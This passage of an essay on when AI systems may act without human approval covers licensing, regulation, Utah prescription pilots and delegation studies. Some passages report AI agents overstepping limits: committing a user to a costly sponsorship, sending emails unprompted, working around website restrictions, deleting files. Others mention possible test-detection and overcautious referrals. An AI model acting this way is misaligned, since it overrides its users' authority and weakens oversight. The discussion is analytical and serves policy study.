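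Their method for finding a system's level of autonomy comes closer to measuring competence. A tester first runs the system without help. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then collaboration, until it does. But this mixes up ability and design, which they wanted to separate. A system that fails without help may be unable to do the task, or its developer may have designed it to wait for approval.

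Someone also has to choose the required success rate. A test with the same rate for every task of a given kind suits the standing-capacity account, while one whose rate rises with the harm a mistake would cause suits the threshold account.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares only error rates, so it doesn't account for whether errors happen together. If 1,000 patients have doctors who each make the wrong diagnosis 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, about 100 patients will be misdiagnosed, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If the doctors are replaced with copies of one system that errs 2 percent of the time, and its errors are also independent, about 20 patients will be misdiagnosed. But if the system's errors all come from one shared fault, there is a 98 percent chance that nobody will be misdiagnosed and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 will. The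 average is still 20, so the formula's recommendation is the same, though no hospital could cope with 1,000 misdiagnoses at once. Kerr and Gruben have a related fear, that a "diagnostic monoculture" would make errors in the shared database harder to find because there would be fewer human diagnoses to compare.

The formula can partly account for whether a mistake is reversible. If someone notices and undoes three-quarters of all mistakes before they do damage, a harm of 20 becomes an average harm of 5, and the weaker system in the example qualifies. But the formula can't show how much people learn from mistakes they recover from. The error rates are only estimates, and if the true rate is 20 percent instead of 10, a company that lets a system draft emails will find out with little harm, while one that lets it delete databases may not find out until it has done serious damage.

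In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider a system's power to affect the world separately from its autonomy. A system that recommends trades has less of this power than one that makes them, and a system acting in a simulation that someone can reset is safer than one acting in a hospital ward. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system is reliably aligned with human aims, has very limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained setting. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because full autonomy means that the principal has lost control of the system.

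Third parties are a bigger problem for both accounts. Suppose a landlord saves time by using a system to screen tenants, but it wrongly rejects some applicants, who lose a home. If the formula counts only harm to him, he should nearly always use the system. Adding the applicants' losses helps, but his convenience can still offset harm to people who never agreed to the exchange. Buchanan and Brock, like Culver and Gert, were asking when others may override a person for her own good. Stopping the landlord protects other people, which even Mill would allow.

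A system can also harm people without making any mistake. Yang and Zhai point out that an AI system that gets its user a scarce concert ticket or a job leaves a rival without one. Only some of this harm is ordinary competition, and we can't tell which from an error rate measured by the user's own interests.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. A system that chooses badly suffers none of the harm, whereas a patient who chooses badly for herself suffers much of it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, explains that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it. A clinician who reviews and endorses a system's diagnosis is accountable for it, but it is less clear who is accountable when no clinician does. Yang and Zhai argue that people who let a system act without interruption accept responsibility for what it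 does, as a car owner does when he lets an AI drive.

That is reasonable for the car owner, but it is harder to apply when his assistant passes a task to another system, which passes part of it to a third that he has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at set points in such a chain, a system must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Since software can't pay damages, a company or an insurer would have to cover any liability the system accepted. They also warn against adding a human who has no real control and is there only to take the blame.

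### Whether an AI could have a claim of its own

All of this assumes that an AI system has no self-determination to protect. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what American law should do if that changes. A state can dissolve a corporation, but it can't revoke the basic rights of a natural person, such as a human being. The usual criteria for natural personhood are sentience and the capacity for self-governance. Alexander and Simon judge that current language models don't meet them, and they don't argue for building systems that would.

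They are most concerned with a right to continue existing. They argue that the law could still require an off-switch if it only suspended the system and preserved its state, much as the law already permits quarantine and involuntary commitment. This right would protect a system from destruction, but it wouldn't give the system authority over anyone else's money or medical care. Saks's surrogates have full rights, and their own interest in deciding still counts for little against the patient's.

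Having its own interests could even make a system a worse delegate. Yang and Zhai imagine a city deciding whether to replace a park with a large charging station. A self-aware system wouldn't need clean air or a quiet street, but it would benefit from more places to charge. A city council would not let a councillor with a stake in the charging company cast the deciding vote, and it would have the same reason not to let the system decide.

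## Licences and case-by-case approval for AI systems

Lawmakers have begun to decide when an AI system may act without a human's approval. Some proposals would require a system to be tested in advance and licensed for a kind of work, which resembles the standing-capacity account. Others would tighten the rules as the possible harm grows, in line with the threshold account. These proposals come from medicine, product safety and compensation law, so their connection to the two accounts of competence is inferred.

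### Licensing AI like a clinician

American regulators treat medical AI as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools in this way, mostly for narrow tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. That works for a program that only flags suspicious lung scans. It works less well for a chatbot that interprets blood tests, suggests antibiotic doses and answers patients' questions, especially if one company built the model and another adapted it. Bressman and his co-authors would license such systems much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, sets out the steps:

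1. The system passes tests of particular skills, the equivalent of doctors' national board examinations.
2. It works under supervision in an accredited health system, in what the proposal calls an AI "residency".
3. Its licence lists what it may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, monitors the results, and can switch the system off.
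5. The system retakes updated tests every year. A board hears complaints and can demand a repair, suspend the licence or revoke it.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) make a similar proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would first have to achieve at least the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it might get a licence, renewable every year or two, to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic.

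Bergman's standard is close to Schöne-Seifert's fixed minimum, but he sets it at an ordinary doctor's ability rather than an ordinary patient's. It is also stricter than the rule for humans, since a doctor can score well below the median and still get a licence. One good reason to be stricter is that abilities that go together in people may not do so in software. A system might pass without being able to notice that a patient is drunk or too frightened to listen, so more of the assessment has to happen during the supervised period than it does for a young doctor.

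Both proposals also take the stakes into account. Bergman's rural system could recommend a drug but not prescribe it without a clinician. On Culver and Gert's account, this restriction is a separate precaution, like a spending limit. Bressman's scheme would make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer liable when the system worked more independently on lower-risk ones.

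In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the flexibility but doubt that licensing could replace central regulation, because someone must still check what harm each model could do before anyone uses it. They also ask whether medical boards, which know how to judge doctors, could acquire the expertise to judge software.

### Two model bills

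Advocacy groups have turned the idea into legislation for American states to copy. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is one example. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators and businesses, has posted a closely related draft from one of its members, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which becomes official policy only if ALEC approves it. Under both, whether the company that runs an AI service needs a licence depends on the patient's condition and on what the AI does.

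| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | Licence only if it orders tests, drugs or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | Licence if its advice replaces a person's own judgement | Licence | Licence |

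Under these tiers, the danger of the work determines who must take the test, but more dangerous work doesn't require a higher pass mark. An AI that acts alone needs the same class of licence whether it offers preventive care or treats heart attacks. Every company would start with a provisional licence under closer state supervision, which would last two years in Cicero's version.

The bills also make it hard to add restrictions. Under ALEC's draft, the state could materially narrow what licensed AI services may do only with evidence of a risk to patients and the votes of six of the board's nine members, so four members could block a new limit. Cicero's summary adds a presumption that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk. Unlike the presumption that adults are competent, this one would favour a company while its patients bore the risk.

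Cicero's best argument is that patients are already suffering from a shortage of doctors, and that many will use unregulated apps if they can't get regulated ones. This changes the comparison that the threshold account makes. If a patient would otherwise see nobody for a month, the AI should be compared with a month without care, and it might pass even if it is worse than a good doctor. The argument is much weaker in a city where the patient could see a doctor that afternoon.

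### Rules that depend on the stakes

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why this definition is awkward for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The same agent may plan a holiday and rank job applicants, and only the second task falls within one of the eight areas.

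Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Many cases will still be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of the 106 AI uses they examined.

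The Act sorts AI systems by area of use, whereas Buchanan and Brock would look at each decision. An agent that manages a company's files may fall outside all eight areas and still be able to delete every file. The Act also barely specifies how able a high-risk system must be. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the technical standards don't set a number, and providers mostly judge their own compliance.

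The EU AI Act is more specific about human control, requiring that people be able to understand a high-risk system's output, disregard it, and stop the system. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the provider must design these measures, but the organisation using the system has no clear duty to carry them out. A stop button also does little good if an agent has already made a payment. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

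A rule about individual actions would cover some cases that a rule about areas misses. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

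Yao proposes that an agent should describe its plan and get the user's confirmation before it does anything that is irreversible, financially significant or legally consequential, or that affects other people. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already ask before some technically risky steps, like running a command. But an agent can commit its user to a contract by sending an ordinary email, which may be technically harmless. Permission given only at installation is also of little help if the agent then works for months. Yao would let users waive some confirmations, and a user who did so knowingly might share the blame for what followed, but permission to send replies would not cover inventing damaging claims about a stranger.

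Like the threshold account, this rule adds a requirement when the stakes are high, but the requirement is permission rather than more ability. Heyneman's agent had no authority to spend his money, however skilfully it negotiated.

### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Doctronic has no licence. Instead, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company, according to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

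Like most of the licensing proposals, the pilot combines a standing permission for one kind of decision with limits based on danger. The system can renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, but no controlled substances or injectables, and it can't start a treatment or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health, and the system checks her earlier prescription. It then recommends a renewal or refers her to a doctor.

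Supervision is meant to shrink in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the company checks 10 percent of cases, and in the third it checks cases at random. Reports differ on how long the first phase was supposed to last. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, puts it at the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 191 drugs would be little more than one patient per drug. In October 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

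Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the system declined to renew, the doctors agreed 69 percent of the time and otherwise called the system overly cautious.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
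|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System did not | 193 | 87 |

The doctors and the system therefore agreed about 85 percent of the time. The 87 overcautious referrals take up patients' time and might leave some without their medicine for a while. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because in a later phase most of them would go straight to the pharmacy. In those cases the first doctor wanted more information. A second doctor reviewed them and usually agreed with the system, so at least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

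That last figure is biased in the system's favour, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses.

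Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, but set up a joint working group with the board and later dropped two drugs from the list. The American College of Physicians objected that renewing a prescription is often harder than it looks. A doctor may need to check laboratory results or side effects, and may discover from a routine request that the patient is getting worse. If so, renewing the 191 drugs isn't a single kind of decision in Culver and Gert's sense, and good results with birth control would be weak evidence about antidepressants.

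A newer Utah pilot has a harder task but lower stakes. Since October, an app from Nolla Health has diagnosed mild to moderate acne from photographs and written first-time prescriptions for eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least 10 percent each month. The company defends the arrangement by pointing out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. On the threshold account, such mild side effects are a good reason to let the app make a harder decision than Doctronic's system does.

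*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the terms Nolla's app must meet to move to the next phase. The app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases in which a patient shouldn't have the drug at all. These terms don't apply to Doctronic, but its system would fail the agreement requirement on the 91 percent figure and pass it on the 97 percent one. A licensing authority therefore has to say in advance how it will count agreement.

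The second test is also weaker than it sounds. If only five of the first 100 patients had a hard stop, an app that missed nearly half of such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all five. The state could learn more by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who shouldn't have the drug, which would be quick and put nobody at risk.

### When the system changes after the test

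An update can change a licensed AI system overnight, for every patient at once, whereas a doctor is much the same a year after passing her examinations. If a licence lasts two years, the system may change many times before anyone tests it again. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the EU's rights assessments because organisations carry them out once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may keep changing.

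Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since it had been overcautious in referring requests. That seems sensible, but a looser system may also approve some of the 193 requests in every 1,000 that it was right to refer. After the change, the first five months of results would describe a system that patients no longer use. Bressman's proposal has the same problem when a board orders a developer to repair a faulty model, because the repaired model isn't the one that passed.

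A licence could cover only the version that the board tested, as Feng and colleagues' certificate nearly does, but developers might then put off safety repairs to avoid a new examination. As a compromise, the board could repeat the whole examination after every update, and require more supervised practice, which is slower and more expensive, only when the new version answers differently or takes on new work. This would be absurd for doctors, but software can be re-examined at little cost, as long as the board keeps the questions secret and replaces them often.

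Even an up-to-date licence may not show that a system will work well in a new place. Bergman wants every hospital to test a system on its own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over. ALEC's draft, by contrast, would generally require a state to accept a licence from another state with similar rules.

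### When approval becomes routine

Approving each action separately avoids the problem of outdated licences, but it works only if the approver reads each request. Yao's rule could produce a great many requests, since almost every email an agent sends affects somebody else.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 100,000 actions in a year and 100 of them are harmful. If it requests approval for every action, its user has to approve 999 for every one she should refuse. She may soon stop reading the requests carefully, and perhaps she catches only 50 of the harmful actions. Suppose instead that the agent requests approval only for the 5,000 actions that look most dangerous, and these include 80 of the harmful ones. With fewer requests to read, she might catch 90 percent of those, or 72. She is better protected, even though 20 harmful actions go ahead without her seeing them. But if the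 agent is poor at recognising danger and its requests include fewer than 56 of the harmful actions, she would do better to skim everything.

Human review can make an AI system's decisions worse, even when the reviewer is careful. In a 2026 *JAMA* article, Emanuel, who co-wrote the licensing proposal with Bergman, and three colleagues argued that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Medical Economics reports their view that a doctor who steps in to correct such a system will probably overrule more good decisions than bad ones. This supports licensing over case-by-case approval, but only for tasks on which the system outperforms humans. Doctronic's results can't show that it does, because they use the doctors' opinions as the right answer.

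The argument also applies only when the reviewer and the system are answering the same question. A doctor who checks a prescription renewal is repeating the system's judgement about whether the drug is still safe, and she may be worse at it. In Heyneman's case, the question was whether he was willing to spend $31,000, and his agent could have found out by asking him.

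## What experiments and surveys show about delegating to AI

AI now seems to be better than people at diagnosing a patient from a written case, though treating a patient involves more than that.

### Diagnosing simulated and real patients

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* that compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, software that makes a language model work like a panel of doctors. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how the simulated cases work. The doctor or the AI reads a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI model, the "gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

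The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses reported in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2 | 36.1 |
| 325 emergency cases that ended in a hospital admission | 80.3 | 46.8 |

The AI's tests would also have cost about a third to a half as much as the doctors'. In the preprint, the AI scored 85.5 percent on the hard cases, while 21 doctors scored 20 percent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that there were too few doctors and that they couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. The doctors in the *Science* study could use reference materials and still trailed by 47 percentage points, which answers part of the objection.

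On the hard cases, these rates mean about 51 wrong diagnoses for the AI and 194 for the doctors. The delegation formula would favour the AI if every mistake did the same harm. But accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, even though missing a heart attack is worse than confusing two rashes that need the same cream.

The patients in both sets were also all ill. Each journal case had a diagnosis to find, and every emergency patient needed a hospital bed. The results therefore can't show how often the AI would find a disease in someone who has none, which matters a great deal in a clinic where most patients would recover without treatment. The gatekeeper is also a more reliable source of information than many real patients, who may panic, forget their symptoms or lie about their drinking.

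Even a perfect score would be evidence only about diagnosis. Candura didn't dispute her doctors' correct diagnosis of gangrene, but she disagreed with them about whether to amputate. A hospital could reasonably let MAI-DxO diagnose patients and still have no grounds for letting it choose their treatment.

TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on a 2025 trial in which 98 patients chatted with Google's AMIE before an appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they flagged one hallucination (a statement with no basis) and clarified something in five cases. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, a doctor watched every conversation live, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies.

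None of the 98 conversations had to be stopped, but the share that would need a stop could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 30 patients in every 1,000. This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, calculated as it was earlier for the trainee who checks prescriptions. AMIE also had a doctor present in these conversations, and nobody knows what the five patients would have done without the clarification.

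The eventual diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56 percent of cases and among its first seven in 90 percent. A doctor about to examine the patient can use a list of seven, but a system that treats patients by itself has to choose one, so the 56 percent figure is more relevant to deciding whether AMIE could work alone.

### Choosing as the patient would

Doctors can often check whether a diagnosis is right, but whether to restart a dying patient's heart depends largely on what the patient wants. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to make that decision and asked 15 people, aged 41 to 68, to train it as their surrogate. Each person then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. The agent and the participants agreed on 65 of the 75 decisions (86.7 percent).

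The researchers cite evidence that human surrogates misjudge patients' wishes about a third of the time. Comparing the agent with that figure favors the agent, because the participants had just told it what they valued, while a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. A simple rule, such as attempting resuscitation only when the patient is likely to recover, might also have matched many of the participants' answers. A fairer test would compare the agent with that rule and with relatives who had read what the participants told the agent.

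The participants disagreed about what such an agent should do. Some wanted it to help them work out their own wishes, while others imagined a surrogate whose decisions a human would have to approve. People can evidently agree with an agent's choices in an exercise without wanting it to make those choices.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

A system can also take an action despite being able to identify it as dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 328 cases in a simulated computer environment. In one kind of case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers turned each case into three tests.

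| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Read a short description of the situation and the action, and say whether it is risky | Above 98 percent |
| Identification | Read the full record of an agent's steps, and say whether they are risky | 78.2 percent on average |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and carry on safely | 13.3 percent on average |

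The drop from the first test to the second resembles a failure of appreciation. Like the models, the woman with dementia who expected her gangrenous feet to heal had the facts but didn't apply them. The drop from the second test to the third is more like the problem in the patients with alcohol-related brain damage, who talk well but don't act on what they say. Both kinds of patient, and most of these models, would pass an interview about risk.

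The real gap is probably smaller, though. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would score perfectly on the first two tests. The researchers also built the cases from runs in which agents had already done something risky, and a model passed the execution test only if it got the highest possible safety score. The 13.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often these agents would behave safely in ordinary work.

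Models also differ from patients in how their failures can be remedied. Adding safety instructions raised Claude 3.5's pass rate on the execution test from 18 to 55 percent. When another copy of the same model criticised each proposed step, using a short summary of the situation, the rate rose to almost 80 percent. Llama 3.1 70B improved too, but only from 5 to 45 percent. Most of the models had the knowledge they needed and used it much more often when the setup required them to.

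An assessor therefore has to test the whole system, including its instructions and any checker. If a company removes the checker after approval, it is running a system that nobody has assessed.

The nine models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, so the pass rates don't describe current systems. The gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it was about as large in the more capable models as in the weaker ones, which was a reason to doubt that general progress would close it. But Tang and colleagues suggest that developers had mostly trained the models to be safe in conversation, not while using tools. If so, models with more training in using tools safely could do much better. Repeating the three tests on such models, with some harmless cases mixed in, would show whether they do.

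### How far models defer to their users

An AI system may also have to weigh a user's right to choose against her welfare, much as a doctor does. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models and 1,649 American adults ten scenarios that each set two values against each other, drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little money saved has had a bad day at work and wants an immediate resignation letter. The AI can write it, which counts as favouring autonomy, or first discuss the consequences with the user and then write whatever the user decides.

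The researchers put each scenario to the models in 21 wordings, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. They compared the oldest and newest models from six developers. Averaging their results across the developers gives these rates of choosing autonomy:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest models | 33 percent | 11 percent |
| Newest models | 11 percent | 10 percent |

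On average, the older models behaved roughly as the threshold account recommends, deferring to users more when less was at stake. The newer ones defer at nearly the same rate whether the stakes are high or low, because they now defer less on small matters. Individual models differ widely, however. The newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models never chose autonomy, while the newest Grok chose it in 41 percent of high-stakes trials and 33 percent of low-stakes ones.

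This is weak evidence about stakes. Autonomy appears in only four of the ten scenarios, and the number of trials implies that two of those were high-stakes and two low-stakes. Rewording a scenario 21 times shows that an answer is stable but doesn't add new situations, so something other than stakes could explain the difference.

Choosing against autonomy in these scenarios can also be fairly mild. The user who wants to resign, for example, still gets the letter after a delay. Roberts would count the delay as interference, but it is far milder than declaring the user incompetent. A better test of the two accounts would keep the user's confusion constant and increase only the harm, as Fogal and Schwan did with Hansel and Gretel.

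People put more weight on autonomy than the models did. It was the top value for 19 percent of participants and for none of the 23 models that answered consistently enough for this comparison. Eighty percent of participants gave it more weight than the average model did. This suggests that current assistants may be more protective than many users would like. But the participants were judging how an AI should treat an imaginary user, and people may want an AI to lecture a stranger about savings but not want to be lectured themselves.

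### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task). Travel tasks averaged highest, at 2.40, and mental health tasks lowest, at 1.51. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 percent of the ratings and none of it in 16 percent.

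Trust in the AI predicted these answers best. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 more points of delegation, after controlling for other factors. People also delegated more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling delegated less, but this effect was about a sixth the size of trust's. The researchers detected no difference in delegation based on how much a task affected people's own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of those they cared about.

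The survey can't separate the effects of ability and stakes, although its results look as if people care about ability and hardly at all about stakes. Someone who thinks a mistake about her medication would be terrible may say that she trusts the AI less, and the analysis would then count an effect of stakes as an effect of trust. The researchers also adjusted for the area of life, so the large difference between travel and mental health doesn't count as an effect of stakes either. They chose the tasks to cover everyday life rather than to vary the harm that a mistake would do.

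The respondents also described in their own words how they would want the AI to work. Almost half wanted it to carry out the task, two-thirds wanted it to help or work alongside them, and many wanted both. One was happy for the AI to find times for an appointment but wanted to approve the booking. People explicitly asked for review or a final say in only 9 percent of the answers, but the question didn't prompt them to.

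A small experiment suggests that many more people want a final say once they see an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails, for five tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
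|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have paused for review. The researchers call this "delegation regret", when a user regrets an agent's action because she hadn't authorised it, even though the agent did it well. Heyneman might have felt the same about his sponsorship in Davos if the agent had negotiated a better price.

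Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students withdrew their trust because the email was irreversible and somebody else would see it, not because the stakes were high, but they admit that their design can't separate these causes. They had labelled the high-stakes assignment task irreversible too, but in that task the agent only told the student which file to submit, whereas the email task required it to act. Students also rated the agent's performance lowest on the email, so doubts about its ability may explain some of the lost trust. The documents were invented and the email went out from a test account, so nobody's grade or reputation was at risk.

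What people say they want may also differ from what they do. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) observed 73 students as they managed posts and user accounts on a website. Fifty had an AI assistant, and the researchers told half of those to use it as much as possible. The students with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting things, the same as for looking things up, and 0.25 for updating. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the study did not show that people used the assistant less as the danger rose.

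Differences between the students mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in how often they used the assistant. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even among those told to rely on it. The researchers suspect that some people are more inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure this.

Dizon and colleagues consider their result on risk inconclusive, because a student could handle a dangerous task by giving more careful instructions without sending fewer messages. The student also loses nothing by deleting a practice record. Still, the study gives designers a reason not to rely on users to hold back when an action is destructive, so a confirmation step for deletions is a sensible precaution.

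So people's stated preferences follow their trust in the system most closely, and the students with OpenClaw also wanted the final say over an action they couldn't undo. None of these studies varied the inputs to the delegation formula, which are the person's error rate, the AI's error rate and the harm a mistake would do. Researchers could tell people both error rates and then raise the harm. If people reason as the threshold account recommends, they should give more of the important decisions to a system that errs less than they do, but if they mainly want to decide for themselves, they should keep those decisions.

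### When the actions are real

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Getting around a restriction takes skill, so a test of ability wouldn't catch this kind of failure, and a more capable system might be better at getting around restrictions. The problem is authority, as it was when OpenClaw sent the students' emails, but here the system had run into a limit and gone past it. Incidents like these are good evidence that a failure can happen outside a simulation. Estimating how often it happens would also require knowing how many similar tasks went smoothly.

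Anthropic's response applied to every evaluation, however well the model did at the task, so Culver and Gert would treat it as a precaution, separate from any judgment of competence. The precaution also makes testing harder. A system without live access can't damage a real website, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A tester could let the system read live pages but block it from submitting anything, which would prevent a false report or an unwanted purchase. The tester would then need another way to find out what the system does when it can submit.
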